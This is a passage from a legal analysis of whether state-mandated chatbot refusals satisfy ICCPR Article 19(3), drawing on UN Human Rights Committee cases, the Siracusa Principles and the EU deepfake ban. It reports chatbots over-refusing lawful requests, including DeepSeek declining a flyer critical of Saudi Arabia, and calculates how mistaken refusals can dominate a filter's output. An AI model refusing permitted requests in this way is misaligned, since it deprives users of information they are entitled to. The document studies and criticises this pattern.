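Under paragraph 22 of General Comment No. 34, a state may not restrict expression on a ground that is not listed in Article 19(3), even if the Covenant accepts that ground for restricting another right. "Public safety", for example, appears in the Covenant's article on peaceful assembly but not in Article 19(3). A state must also apply a restriction only for the purpose for which it was made, so it cannot adopt a filter to protect children and then use it to hide a corruption case.

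The table is a starting point for assessing common refusals. "Fits" means only that the state has an aim listed in Article 19(3), and it would still have to prove necessity.

| What the chatbot refuses | Aim the state could cite | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A method of suicide | Public health | Fits |
| A fake news report of an earthquake | Public order | Fits |
| A sexual image of a real person without consent | Rights of others, morals | Fits |
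| An invented criminal accusation against a named person | Reputations of others | Fits, even if the person is a politician |
| A peaceful argument for a region's independence | National security | Doubtful |
| Help with organising a lawful strike | National security, public order | Doubtful |
| Accurate information about killings by the army | National security | Does not fit unless disclosure would cause real harm to security |
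| Criticism of the ruling party | National security, public order | Does not fit |
| Neutral information about same-sex relationships | Morals, public health | Does not fit |
| An answer that embarrasses the country | Reputations of others | Does not fit |

A single rule can restrict several kinds of content. China's rules for companion chatbots, for example, put suicide and separatism in the same list, but a legitimate aim for restricting one doesn't justify restricting the other.

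### National security and public order

National security is a legitimate aim, and a state can clearly cite it when it stops a chatbot from revealing troop positions. The term's limits are harder to define. The Siracusa Principles, which international lawyers drew up in 1984 to guide the use of the Covenant's limitation clauses, confine national security to protecting a nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. The Principles do not bind states, but they provide a workable test.

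Russian officials use the term much more broadly. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) finds that Russian military publications have treated the formation of values and collective identity as a main security battlefield since at least 2014. Hostile states do run covert campaigns to influence public opinion, and a government may defend its people against them, but a citizen who asks a chatbot what happened in Bucha is not a victim of one. If any answer that might change people's values threatened security, the closed list of legitimate aims would no longer exclude anything.

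Under paragraph 30, a state may not use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security. Paragraph 38 adds that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army. Russia's ban on "discrediting" the armed forces prohibits such criticism. The strongest defence of the ban is that soldiers' morale matters in wartime. This might justify stopping a targeted appeal to a unit to desert, but not making a chatbot refuse to tell civilians how other civilians died.

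*Sohn v. Republic of Korea* is relevant when a chatbot refuses to help organise people. Sohn, a trade union leader, had joined a statement supporting a shipyard strike. The Korean government argued that the statement was a disguised call for a national strike and threatened national security. The Committee rejected that defence. An assessor could cite the case if a state required chatbots to refuse help with a lawful strike. Chinese models often refuse such help when the strike is in China.

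Public order is a broader aim. The Siracusa Principles define it as the rules that keep society functioning or the fundamental principles on which society is founded, and they count respect for human rights among those principles. The Human Rights Committee gives modest examples, such as regulating speeches in a particular public place and keeping order in court (paragraph 31). A ban on generating fake disaster reports serves a similar purpose, since a false evacuation order can send people onto dangerous roads.

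"Social stability" in China's rules could include aims that Article 19(3) permits, but it could also include silence about a strike or a bank failure. Under paragraph 43 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 34, states may not bar an information system from publishing material only because it criticises the government or the political system the government supports. Under paragraph 23, Article 19(3) can never justify silencing advocacy of "multi-party democracy, democratic tenets and human rights". A rule that made a chatbot refuse to write an essay in favour of multi-party elections in China would therefore have no legitimate aim.

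China could argue that its rules forbid "incitement" to subvert state power, not criticism. A ban on incitement to violent overthrow would serve national security and could justify a refusal to help plan an armed attack. But China would have to show that it applies the rule that narrowly. Researchers found that Chinese models refuse requests involving peaceful criticism at high rates, which suggests that it does not, although some of these refusals may be due to developers' excessive caution.

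### The reputation of others

Article 19(3) allows restrictions to protect the rights or reputations of "others", meaning people, individually or as members of a community (General Comment No. 34, paragraph 28). A state can't use this aim to protect its country's image, which is not a person's reputation. The aim does fit restrictions on false stories like those Gemma generated about Senator Blackburn and Robby Starbuck, because an invented crime can ruin a person's reputation, including a politician's.

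In paragraph 38 of General Comment No. 34, the Human Rights Committee says that insulting a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty, and that even heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism. It expresses concern about laws on lèse-majesté, disrespect for flags and the honour of officials. Under paragraph 47, states should not apply defamation laws to statements that cannot be verified. Whether Modi's policies are fascist is largely a matter of opinion, so the Indian government could not easily cite his reputation as grounds for stopping Gemini from discussing it. The argument for restricting vulgar remarks about a president's late mother is stronger, because she held no office and the remarks add little to public debate.

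The same part of Article 19(3) protects the rights of others, including the right to vote. A state may therefore act against a chatbot that gives voters a false polling date. The state may not cite that aim to stop political debate, including calls to boycott an election in which voting is voluntary (paragraph 28). A rule that made chatbots refuse every question about parties and candidates would be hard to present as protecting voters.

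### Morals and *Fedotova v. Russia*

On 30 March 2009 Irina Fedotova stood near a secondary school in Ryazan with posters reading "Homosexuality is normal" and "I am proud of my homosexuality". Police stopped her, and a court fined her 1,500 roubles under a regional ban on "propaganda of homosexuality" among minors.

Russia argued that the ban protected children's morals, health and development. Its Constitutional Court had upheld the ban because such propaganda could give children "perverted conceptions" about the equal social value of traditional and non-traditional families. Russia added that Fedotova had deliberately tried to involve children in the discussion, that the fine was the lowest available and that communities had asked for such laws.

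Russia also had a helpful precedent in *Hertzberg v. Finland*, the 1982 broadcasting case in which the Committee accepted public morals as a justification for a Finnish law against publicly encouraging "indecent behaviour between persons of the same sex". The International Commission of Jurists, which gave Fedotova a legal opinion, replied that sexual orientation had since become a protected status and that even a legitimate aim could not justify discrimination.

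The UN Human Rights Committee reasoned as follows:

1. The concept of morals comes from many traditions, so a restriction that protects them must not rest exclusively on one (paragraph 10.5).
2. The restriction must also respect the universality of human rights and the ban on discrimination, which covers sexual orientation.
3. The Ryazan law punished propaganda of homosexuality but not of heterosexuality or of sexuality in general.
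4. Russia gave no reasonable and objective criteria for the difference, and no evidence to support it (paragraph 10.6).
5. Fedotova had not tried to involve children in sexual activity or to advocate an orientation. She was expressing her identity and seeking understanding for it (paragraph 10.7).

ILGA-Europe's *Russia* reports that the Committee found Russia had violated Articles 19 and 26 (equality before the law). It ordered Russia to repay the fine and costs and to bring the law into line with the Covenant. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Russia*, the decision in effect reversed *Hertzberg*. Russia instead passed a national ban in 2013 and extended it to audiences of all ages in 2022.

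If Russian law makes a chatbot refuse to tell an adult where to find a support group for gay people, the reasoning in *Fedotova* applies with more force than it did to the posters, because she asked for the information and the state can't rely on the immaturity of children. But a rule against sexually explicit answers to children could have the legitimate aim of protecting morals or children's rights if it treated gay and straight content alike.

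Russia has a better argument on the AI values check than it had in *Fedotova*. Decree No. 809 refers to Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Judaism as influences on the country's values, so Russia can deny that the values come exclusively from one tradition. It can also say that they are written in a published decree and are not customary law. But the Committee would still reject a discriminatory rule that several traditions shared. Some of the 17 values also do not concern morals. A citizen may think it immoral to refuse military service, but a state that makes chatbots promote "service to the Fatherland" seems to be pursuing loyalty, which is not one of the aims listed in Article 19(3).

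### When Article 20 requires a prohibition

Article 19(3) allows states to restrict expression, and Article 20 of the Covenant requires them to do so in some cases. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that states must have laws against war propaganda and must ban advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A state may therefore be carrying out a duty under the Covenant when it makes a chatbot refuse to write a leaflet for a user urging her neighbours to attack a religious minority.

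A state's duty to prohibit certain speech under Article 20 does not exempt it from the three-part test. Paragraph 50 of General Comment No. 34 requires a restriction based on Article 20 to comply with Article 19(3) as well, and paragraph 52 requires the state to justify both the prohibition and its details. The state must still write a precise law, protect an aim listed in Article 19(3), such as the rights of a minority, and go no further than necessary.

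Article 20 covers advocacy that amounts to incitement, so it does not require chatbots to refuse questions about a past massacre or to avoid quoting hateful speech in order to explain it. Under paragraph 48 of General Comment No. 34, blasphemy laws are incompatible with the Covenant except in the circumstances of Article 20(2), and states may not use them to prevent criticism of religious leaders or comment on doctrine. China's category "promotion of ethnic hatred" is close to Article 20, but the state would have to limit it to incitement before it could claim that the Covenant required the refusal.

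The ban on war propaganda does not support Russia's military censorship. The Committee explained in General Comment 11 (1983) that the ban concerns propaganda that threatens or results in aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. That might include a chatbot answer urging people to support an invasion, but it does not include a report of soldiers killing civilians.

An assessor should also check for reservations to Article 20. The United States made one, so Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech that its constitution protects.

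### Sovereignty, culture and the margin of appreciation

Governments that want control over chatbots often say that they are defending their culture. Their best argument rests on the fact that no language model is neutral, because its developer chooses the training data and rewards some answers over others. A few American and Chinese companies make those choices for much of the world. Their models already apply one country's sensitivities to users in another, as the Oversight Board's tests from Australia showed. It therefore seems odd to let foreign companies decide what a chatbot will discuss but deny that power to an elected parliament.

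The Covenant offers some support for this view. Article 1 recognises the right of peoples to freely determine their political status and pursue their cultural development. Article 19(3) mentions morals without defining them, perhaps because the states that negotiated it knew they would never agree on a definition. National institutions also know their society better than a committee of 18 experts in Geneva.

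Vladimir Putin made a version of the argument in November 2026. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that he called for Russian models to protect "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values". He also proposed preinstalling Russian AI apps on devices, and presented this as giving citizens a choice between Russian and foreign models. His concern about foreign influence has some basis, because Russian companies already rely heavily on Chinese open models, whose developers had to follow China's values.

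Sovereignty and self-determination are good reasons to build more models. A state can pay for training data in minority languages or support a national chatbot, which would give citizens more choice. The Global Network Initiative recommends inclusive datasets and support for local models. The argument is much weaker as a defence of mandated refusals, which reduce the information available to citizens. Article 19(2) protects information "regardless of frontiers", and Article 19(3) does not list sovereignty as a ground for restricting it. Article 1 gives the right of self-determination to peoples, who can hardly exercise it freely if their government decides what they may find out.

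The remaining dispute is about who decides whether a restriction is necessary. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments a margin of appreciation, especially on morals. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned an English schoolbook with a chapter on sex, it reasoned that national authorities can assess what their country's morals require better than an international judge can. The UN Human Rights Committee rejects the margin of appreciation for freedom of expression in paragraph 36 of General Comment No. 34 and decides for itself whether a restriction was necessary.

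Critics object to the Committee's refusal to allow states a margin of appreciation. The decision it cites, *Länsman v. Finland*, concerned minority rights and quarrying near Sámi reindeer herders, not speech. In *Hertzberg*, which did concern speech, the Committee accepted that morals vary widely and allowed national authorities "a certain margin of discretion". The Siracusa Principles also accept some discretion on morals. In a 2016 article, the legal scholar Dominic McGoldrick defended the European doctrine and argued that the Committee should adopt it.

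C-Fam, an American group that campaigns for conservative positions at the UN, stresses in *Russia Rejects UN Committee Edict on Homosexual Propaganda* that the Committee's decisions are neither binding nor enforceable and that the treaty itself lists morals as a ground for limiting speech. Both points have some basis. The Committee cannot enforce its views, though it regards them as having some characteristics of a judicial decision. But in *Fedotova* it objected to a rule that singled out one group without a good reason, and did not deny that states may protect morals.

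Defenders of the Committee worry that deferring to governments would harm minorities. Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli scholar of international law, argued in 1999 that the margin of appreciation conflicts with universal human rights and is particularly unsuitable when a majority restricts a minority's rights. In the case of chatbots, a government could define the nation's morals by decree, choose the institute that tests chatbots against them, and then ask an international body to defer to its judgment.

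The dispute over the margin of appreciation makes no difference for many refusals. The discretion that the Siracusa Principles allow states does not extend to discrimination. In *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), the European Court found that Russia's propaganda laws violated freedom of expression even after allowing for the margin. The court also gives governments little latitude over political speech, so a ban on criticising a president or an army would probably fail under either approach.

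The choice matters more for a rule that makes chatbots refuse to write sexually explicit fiction for adults. Suppose the rule is clear, applies equally to gay and straight characters and has wide public support. If the government had a margin of appreciation, it could rely heavily on its own view of public morals. Under paragraph 36, it would have to identify a specific threat to morals from stories that adults request and read in private.

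## Testing necessity and proportionality

A mandated refusal can rest on a clear law and serve an aim listed in Article 19(3) but still be unlawful because it is unnecessary. Suppose cholera breaks out in a port city, and several chatbots tell residents to disinfect their drinking water with a dangerous amount of bleach. A published law on epidemics lets the health ministry restrict what chatbots say about a named disease, and the ministry orders every provider to refuse all questions about cholera. The order aims to protect public health from a real danger, but an assessor still has to ask whether the ministry needed to block the whole subject.

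### Five questions

The UN Human Rights Committee sets out the standard in paragraphs 33 to 35 of General Comment No. 34. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), the published version of the principles that lawyers drafted in 1984, cover much of the same ground. Together they give an assessor five questions:

1. Is there a specific threat? The state must describe it "in specific and individualized fashion" (paragraph 35). Siracusa Principle 10 asks for "a pressing public or social need" and an objective assessment of it.
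2. Does the expression cause the threat, directly and immediately?
3. Would the refusal reduce the threat?
4. Would a milder measure do the same job?
5. Does the refusal protect more than it costs? The answer depends partly on the kind of expression and the medium. Public debate about political figures has a particularly high value (paragraph 34).

A restriction that fails any of these requirements is unlawful. Officials and courts must also respect proportionality when they apply a law, so a regulator can violate Article 19 by applying a well-drafted statute too broadly.

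The ministry has a strong case for blocking answers to the first question and a weak one for the others. A wrong dose can poison someone within hours, so the connection between an answer about dosage and the harm is direct. Telling residents which districts have contaminated water poisons nobody, and blocking that answer may even spread the disease, because residents who don't get it may keep drinking the water.

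Paragraph 33 gives one example of a restriction that failed the necessity test and one that passed. In *Ballantyne v. Canada* (1993), Quebec had banned outdoor commercial signs in English to protect the French language. The Committee thought Quebec could have protected French in other ways, for instance by requiring signs in both languages. In *Ross v. Canada* (2000), a school board moved a teacher who had published antisemitic writings to a job outside the classroom. The Committee accepted this as necessary to protect Jewish children in the district. Canada could point to a finding about the effect on a particular group of children, and the transfer addressed the teacher's contact with pupils.

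A refusal can be effective without preventing every case of harm. But many topic bans mainly stop people who ask plainly, such as students, because someone determined to get an answer can rephrase the question or use a foreign model. If the state wants to stop saboteurs, it has to explain how refusing to answer students helps.

### What failing to specify a threat looks like

Keun-Tae Kim helped found a South Korean coalition for democracy. At its inaugural meeting in January 1989, he and his colleagues distributed documents and read them out to about 4,000 people. The documents criticised the government and its foreign allies and called for reunification with North Korea. Courts convicted Kim under the National Security Law, which punished people who benefited an "anti-State organization", and sentenced him to two years for this and other offences. The Supreme Court held that it was enough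 for him to know that his activity could benefit North Korea.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Communication Nº 574/1994* (1998) accepts that a law authorised Kim's conviction but finds that South Korea had not shown why it was necessary (paragraphs 12.3 to 12.5). The government had a serious argument, because it was technically still at war with the North, which wanted to overthrow it and used many of the same phrases as Kim's documents. But people in the South already knew North Korea's policies well, and nobody had explained how an undefined "benefit" to the North created a risk, or how large the risk was. The courts had not considered whether Kim's speech had any additional effect on its audience that threatened public security. South Korea had also prosecuted Kim under its laws on demonstrations and violence, and did not say why it needed to punish his words as well.

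One member, Nisuke Ando, dissented. He pointed out that Kim's convictions also covered demonstrations at which people threw thousands of petrol bombs and injured 134 police officers. In his view, reading out the documents had led to that disorder, and the Committee had no information proving otherwise. Such a link would matter a great deal if South Korea had shown it, but relying on the lack of contrary evidence reverses the burden of proof, which lies with the state.

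The UN Human Rights Committee's *Hak-Chul Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004) concerns Shin's painting *Rice Planting*. It showed villagers celebrating a harvest and, below them, a farmer ploughing Coca-Cola, Rambo, Ronald Reagan, tanks and other symbols of foreign and military power into the sea. A prosecution expert told the court that the happy villagers represented North Korea and that the picture incited revolution. The expert was a former North Korean spy who had once taught painting and worked for a police institute at the time. The courts convicted Shin and confiscated the painting, although the national gallery had exhibited a copy in 1994.

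South Korea told the Committee that the confiscation was lawful, but did not say which aim in Article 19(3) it served. The Committee noted that the Korean courts had relied on national security, but found a violation because the state had offered no "individualized justification" for seizing this painting and convicting this artist (paragraph 7.3). It called for the painting's return.

*Kim* is the more useful precedent, because South Korea argued its case there and still lost. A government that makes a chatbot refuse questions about its army's conduct might similarly claim that the answers help an enemy. It would have to explain what the enemy gains when a citizen learns something foreign newspapers have already printed, and why its laws against sabotage and violence are not enough. The phrase "harming the national image" in China's rules resembles the undefined "benefit" in *Kim* because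 it describes a bad result without identifying anyone who would suffer from it.

Two of the Siracusa Principles narrow the security argument further. Under Principle 30, a state cannot cite national security to address merely local or isolated threats to law and order, such as a protest outside one factory. Under Principle 32, a state responsible for systematic human rights violations may not cite national security to suppress opposition to them. That would weaken the security argument for making chatbots refuse to discuss a massacre by the state's own soldiers.

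Article 4 of the ICCPR lets a state suspend some obligations, including parts of Article 19, when an emergency such as war threatens the life of the nation. Siracusa Principle 53 rules out suspension where ordinary restrictions would be adequate. The state must also officially proclaim the emergency and immediately notify the other parties to the Covenant. If it has not done so, an assessor should apply the ordinary test of necessity and proportionality.

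### Comparing a topic ban with milder measures

The health ministry could have responded to the cholera outbreak in several other ways:

| Measure | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correction or label | The chatbot answers and adds the ministry's safe dose | Some users will ignore it |
| Refusal of one harmful output | The chatbot refuses to recommend unsafe doses and answers everything else | The provider must recognise bad advice in many different wordings |
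| Age limit | Only adults get the restricted answers | Little use here, since adults make the same mistake, and checking ages costs users their privacy |
| Notice | The chatbot says that an order blocked the answer and where to get help | The user still lacks the answer |
| Territorial limit | The refusal applies only in the affected country | Users can disguise their location |
| Later liability | A provider that gave reckless advice pays for the injuries | Compensation comes after the poisoning |

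The ministry could combine the first two. A chatbot that gives the official dose and declines to recommend a higher one would protect residents better than one that refuses to discuss the disease. The state would be adding information and leaving most of the original speech unchanged, as with bilingual signs in Quebec.

Notifying users that an answer has been blocked makes the restriction less intrusive. A security agency may have good reason to block an answer but no good reason to let the chatbot respond as if none existed. With an open refusal, the user knows to look elsewhere and has a decision to appeal. A notice can name the law behind the refusal without repeating the information, although for some military secrets even a notice would reveal what the state is hiding. Social media companies already do something similar. The Oversight Board reports that Meta adopted its recommendation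 on such notices in 2024 and published evidence that users were told when a government request had led to a removal.

Liability imposed after the fact can restrict speech as much as a mandated refusal, because a company may block a whole topic itself if the penalty for one bad answer could ruin it. The Global Network Initiative warns governments that shifting liability for AI-generated content to intermediaries may lead those intermediaries to remove too much. Liability is less restrictive only if the law defines the harm narrowly and excuses a provider that took reasonable care.

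It also matters whether the state restricts a model's inputs or its outputs. The Global Network Initiative considers conditions on inputs, such as training data, likely to have disproportionate and unintended effects if they are meant to restrict what the model says. It accepts that limits on outputs can be narrower, provided they target illegal content. It also notes that retraining a model is hard. When the cholera outbreak ends, a ministry can cancel an order to filter answers more easily than a developer can restore medical texts it removed from the training data.

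A government can defend a topic ban by arguing that no milder measure works yet. On the first day of an outbreak, providers may be unable to separate safe doses from unsafe ones, and a simple rule is easier to follow quickly. This argument could justify blocking all dosing advice for a few days while engineers fix the problem. It becomes less convincing every week, and it does not justify blocking questions about where the contaminated water is.

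### Generic bans and prior censorship

Paragraph 43 of General Comment No. 34 says that restrictions on websites and other information systems should generally be "content-specific", and that generic bans on the operation of certain sites and systems are incompatible with Article 19(3). The paragraph applies most naturally to a state that blocks a chatbot completely, as China does with some foreign services.

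The requirement that restrictions be content-specific applies to a topic ban only by analogy. The state could argue that the ban meets it by naming the content and leaving the chatbot running, but a topic is a very loose description of content. A ban on "cholera" would block a hospital's address and the history of medicine along with a dangerous dose. Paragraph 39 of General Comment No. 34 allows a ban on a particular publication only if it has specific content that the state can legitimately prohibit and that cannot be separated from the rest. A printed book may have such content, but a chatbot composes each answer separately, so it can usually withhold one and give the next.

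Some lawyers would stop the analysis before testing necessity and proportionality and call the refusal prior censorship, because the state prevents the words from appearing. That argument has a firm basis in Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, a regional treaty. Under Article 13, expression "shall not be subject to prior censorship" and can only lead to later liability, with an exception for public entertainments to protect children. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights applied the article against Chile for banning the film *The Last Temptation of Christ*.

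Unlike the American Convention, the ICCPR does not expressly ban prior censorship. The United States signed the American Convention but never ratified it, and the other states considered here are outside the region, so a preventive measure in any of them must be tested against the same five questions as any other restriction. A state could argue, correctly for any one individual, that a refusal is milder than punishment, since Kim went to prison and a chatbot user merely gets no answer. But a court convicts one speaker after reading what he said, while a refusal affects everyone who asks and leaves no answer for a court to read.

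### How a low error rate can produce mostly mistaken refusals

Even a justified rule will make a chatbot refuse some questions it should answer. The number of these mistakes depends heavily on how rare the forbidden questions are.

Suppose users ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, and the rule requires it to refuse 100 of them. At the Chinese standard's 95% minimum, it refuses 95 of those. If it also wrongly refuses 5% of the other 9,900, the most the standard allows, that adds 495 over-refusals. Over-refusals then make up 84% of its 590 refusals, yet its developer could truthfully say that it handled 95% of all the questions correctly.

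If the chatbot wrongly refuses only 0.5% of the questions it should answer, it makes about 50 such mistakes, and the share of its refusals that are wrong falls to about 34%. The table shows how this share changes with the proportion of forbidden questions. The chatbot refuses 95% of forbidden questions in every case.

| Forbidden questions in 10,000 | Over-refusals as a share of all refusals, at a 5% error rate | At a 0.5% error rate |
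|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 84% |
| 100 | 84% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 5% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how Chinese chatbots behave. Testers apply the 5% ceiling only to the must-answer bank, which includes many sensitive subjects. Chatbots are much less likely to refuse everyday requests, such as recipes, so their error rate across everything users ask is probably well below the ceiling. It could be above the ceiling on political questions, because the bank need not contain difficult ones. The 95 "correct" refusals are also not necessarily lawful under Article 19, because they are correct only by the standard's own terms, which may cover peaceful criticism.

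The calculation matters for the fifth question because each mistaken refusal is part of the harm the restriction does. Paragraph 21 of General Comment No. 34 says that the relation "between norm and exception must not be reversed". If most of what a filter blocks is lawful even under the state's own rule, it is hard to call the filter narrow. A state that mandates refusals should therefore be able to say how often chatbots wrongly refuse real users. A state that punishes missed refusals but ignores mistaken ones gives providers no reason to limit the mistaken ones. China at least sets a ceiling on mistaken refusals, which counts in its favour.

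The harm from mistaken refusals depends on what the chatbot refuses to provide, as well as how many users are affected. Ten users who can't find out whether their water is safe lose more than a hundred who can't get a joke about a politician.

### What the evidence on persuasion would justify

Governments have a better argument for regulating chatbots than they had for regulating pamphlets. One chatbot can hold separate conversations with millions of people and answer each person's objections for as long as they continue. If it misleads them, a court will not hear the case until months later, and a correction may not reach the people it misled.

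Recent experiments support the claim that AI persuades well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues report four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, that compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

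Measurements of AI persuasion help a state show what additional effect the speech has on its audience, one of the questions South Korea failed to answer in *Kim*. A government can now cite these measurements instead of relying on a judge's impression of a painting. But they show that AI can change minds in general, not that a particular answer threatens national security or public order. A donation to Save the Children threatens neither, so the state still has to identify the harm that persuasion would cause.

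The experiments also suggest a milder measure that could work. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to producing more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length. A state worried about automated political campaigns could therefore consider limiting how fast and how much a campaign's chatbot writes to each voter. It could also require the campaign to disclose that a machine is writing and who is paying for it. These rules would apply equally to every party and would not require anyone to decide which opinions are acceptable.

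Even these rules would need a justification. Information persuades people partly because it is useful, and Article 19(2) protects their right to receive it. A speed limit is easier to defend for campaign messages than for a chatbot that a voter chose to consult. Timing could also make a rule more acceptable. Paragraph 37 accepts that a state may restrict opinion polls immediately before an election, but it criticises states that blocked sources of political commentary during election periods.

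None of this evidence supports making a chatbot refuse to say how many people died at Bucha or what happened in Tiananmen Square. A government that defends such refusals on the ground that facts also persuade people is objecting to what people would conclude from the truth.

The same findings are a reason to fear state control of chatbots. If talking with an AI changes minds more effectively than talking with a champion debater, a ministry that dictates the AI's answers has an unusually powerful means of propaganda. The more persuasive chatbots are, the more a plan such as Boris Rapoport's to build state ideology into AI would harm their users.

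### Refusals that reach users abroad

A refusal may serve a purpose at home but not abroad. The Oversight Board found that DeepSeek-V3 refused a request from Australia to make a flyer criticising the Saudi government and said, among other things, that the flyer could violate Saudi law. A flyer in Australia does not obviously threaten public order in Saudi Arabia. AEI's *Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes such effects as extending "the long arm of restrictive governments" into free countries.

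It is still uncertain why some models refused critical material about restrictive jurisdictions more often than about permissive ones. The gap was 26 and 28 percentage points for DeepSeek's two models, but 29 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Suzor, one of the Board members behind the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

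If a state demands such a refusal, the least intrusive means will often be to limit it to that state's territory. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies have complied with restrictive national laws by blocking content in one country and leaving it available elsewhere. A provider that runs a chatbot on its own servers can use a filter to do the same. The Board adds that companies building on a model may find it much harder to override a restriction inside the model than to set their own policies. A restriction built into the model to satisfy one state can therefore affect people who use a bank's assistant or a writing app in other countries.

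A filter may not be enough when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then run a copy on a private computer, including people in the state that demanded the refusal. That state can argue that only a change to the weights would protect its population. This argument is strong for instructions on making a nerve agent, because one copy in the wrong hands could kill many people and users elsewhere lose nothing they should have. It is weak for requests about a death toll or a petition, because the gain at home is small or illegitimate and the loss extends to every country where people use the model.

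There is a separate dispute over whether a user abroad can complain under the ICCPR. Article 2(1) obliges each state to protect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long read "and" to require both conditions. On that reading, a user in Nairobi has no claim against a foreign government.

The Human Rights Committee holds that a state's obligations under the Covenant can extend beyond its territory. In *López Burgos v. Uruguay* (1981), which concerned a man kidnapped by Uruguayan agents in Buenos Aires, the Committee held that Uruguay could not do in Argentina what it could not lawfully do at home. Its General Comment 31 covers anyone within a state's power or "effective control", wherever that person is. In 2018 the Committee went further for the right to life and included people whom a state's activities affect in a direct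 and reasonably foreseeable way.

The user in Nairobi is not under a foreign regulator's effective control in the sense of *López Burgos*. The regulator has not detained her, and she can probably switch to another chatbot. If every foreseeable effect on foreign readers created jurisdiction, anyone in the world who wanted to read a book withdrawn under a state's ordinary libel law might have rights against that state. However, the regulator does control the act that deprives her of the answer, because it gives orders to a developer on its own territory. Article 19(2) also protects information "regardless of frontiers", which would mean little if a state could freely stop information from leaving. The Committee has not decided a case like this. Her claim is arguable if the state demanded a worldwide refusal, but weak if the refusal spread only because the developer used the same model everywhere.

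A domestic user can avoid the dispute over whether foreigners have claims of their own, because she is plainly within the state's jurisdiction. She can cite the refusals abroad as evidence that the measure reaches further than its purpose requires, and the Committee could then consider them when assessing whether the state used the least intrusive means. For mainland China, this argument remains hypothetical.

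### A mandate more likely to pass

In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to ban AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images of people who have not consented, with effect from 2 December 2026. To comply, a service that generates images has to refuse some requests, so the EU is also mandating refusals. All 27 member states are parties to the ICCPR.

The threat from sexual images of real people is easy to specify. A fake nude made from a classmate's photograph humiliates her, and sexual images of a real child injure that child again whenever they circulate. Because the output directly causes the harm, the state doesn't need to predict what readers will think or do. Article 19(3) recognizes the state's aim of protecting the rights of others.

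The ban will not stop people who already have an unrestricted model on their own computers. It can still be effective, because many people who would never install such a model might misuse a tool built into an app, as Grok users did in January 2026.

The milder measures work badly here. A label saying "made by AI" does not undo the humiliation, because viewers can know that a nude is fake and still share it. Liability after the fact can punish the person who made the image, but by then other people may have copied it. An age limit would do nothing for the victim of an adult user. Refusing to generate the image is therefore close to the least intrusive measure that would protect the victim.

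The ban also restricts expression fairly little, because it covers a type of image rather than the whole subject. A chatbot can still explain the law on sexual abuse, help a survivor write to the police or discuss how abusers groom children. A health ministry's ban would be similarly narrow if it covered only dangerous doses.

A wholly invented image of a child is a harder case because it may depict no real victim. A state then has to rely on other harms, such as the difficulty police have in telling such images from photographs of children who need rescuing. A crude cartoon of a naked president might be political satire, so a rule for realistic images of private people should not automatically cover it. A service also can't easily tell whether the person in a photograph consented.

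Over-refusal is a problem for this ban too. Forbidden requests are probably a small share of all image requests, so a cautious filter could block far more medical drawings, classical nudes and pictures of breastfeeding than abusive images. The ban's aim is important enough to justify some of these mistakes. European regulators should still measure them and expect providers to correct them, because a ban can be lawful without justifying every refusal a company makes under it.

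## What developers and users can do about an unlawful mandate

If a regulator unlawfully orders a provider to hide a death toll, the state violates Article 19, but a provider that obeys does not, because the ICCPR binds only states. The provider's responsibilities come from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the Principles, which create no new obligations in international law, every company, whatever its size, should avoid causing or contributing to human rights abuses and put right the harm it does cause.

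Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate, and when it conflicts with human rights they should "seek ways to honour" those rights. According to the official commentary, they should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts. A provider that obeys a censorship order can therefore still meet its responsibility, but it needs to show what it did to limit the harm.

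It is less clear whether a company may break the law. Principle 23 starts with compliance, but BIICL, a British research institute for international law, lists "responsible non-compliance" as a possible response to conflicting laws, along with delay, legal action and leaving the country.

### From the demand to the filter

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a dam collapse, an official telephones a provider and tells it to stop its chatbot from discussing the number of deaths. The provider should first ask for the demand in writing. The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of technology firms, human rights groups, investors and academics. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, member companies should request the legal basis for the demand, the agency's name, and the name, title and signature of the official. If the law allows spoken demands, or in an emergency, the company should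 keep its own record, which may later be a user's best evidence.

Asking can backfire, because an official who might have dropped the matter may issue a formal order that goes further than the telephone call. Officials may also leave no time for questions. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) relays an Axios report that American officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw two new models or face licensing restrictions. According to Axios's source, the officials cited a national security threat without giving details. That demand concerned access to the models, not what they could discuss, but a regulator could impose a topic ban with as little notice.

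A provider that receives an order should read it as narrowly as the wording honestly allows. If an order issued after a dam failure forbids "unconfirmed casualty figures", the chatbot can still give the official figure, report that families dispute it and explain why the dam failed. The regulator may say that it meant the whole subject and fine the provider. This risk is especially high in Russia, where courts interpret the speech laws broadly.

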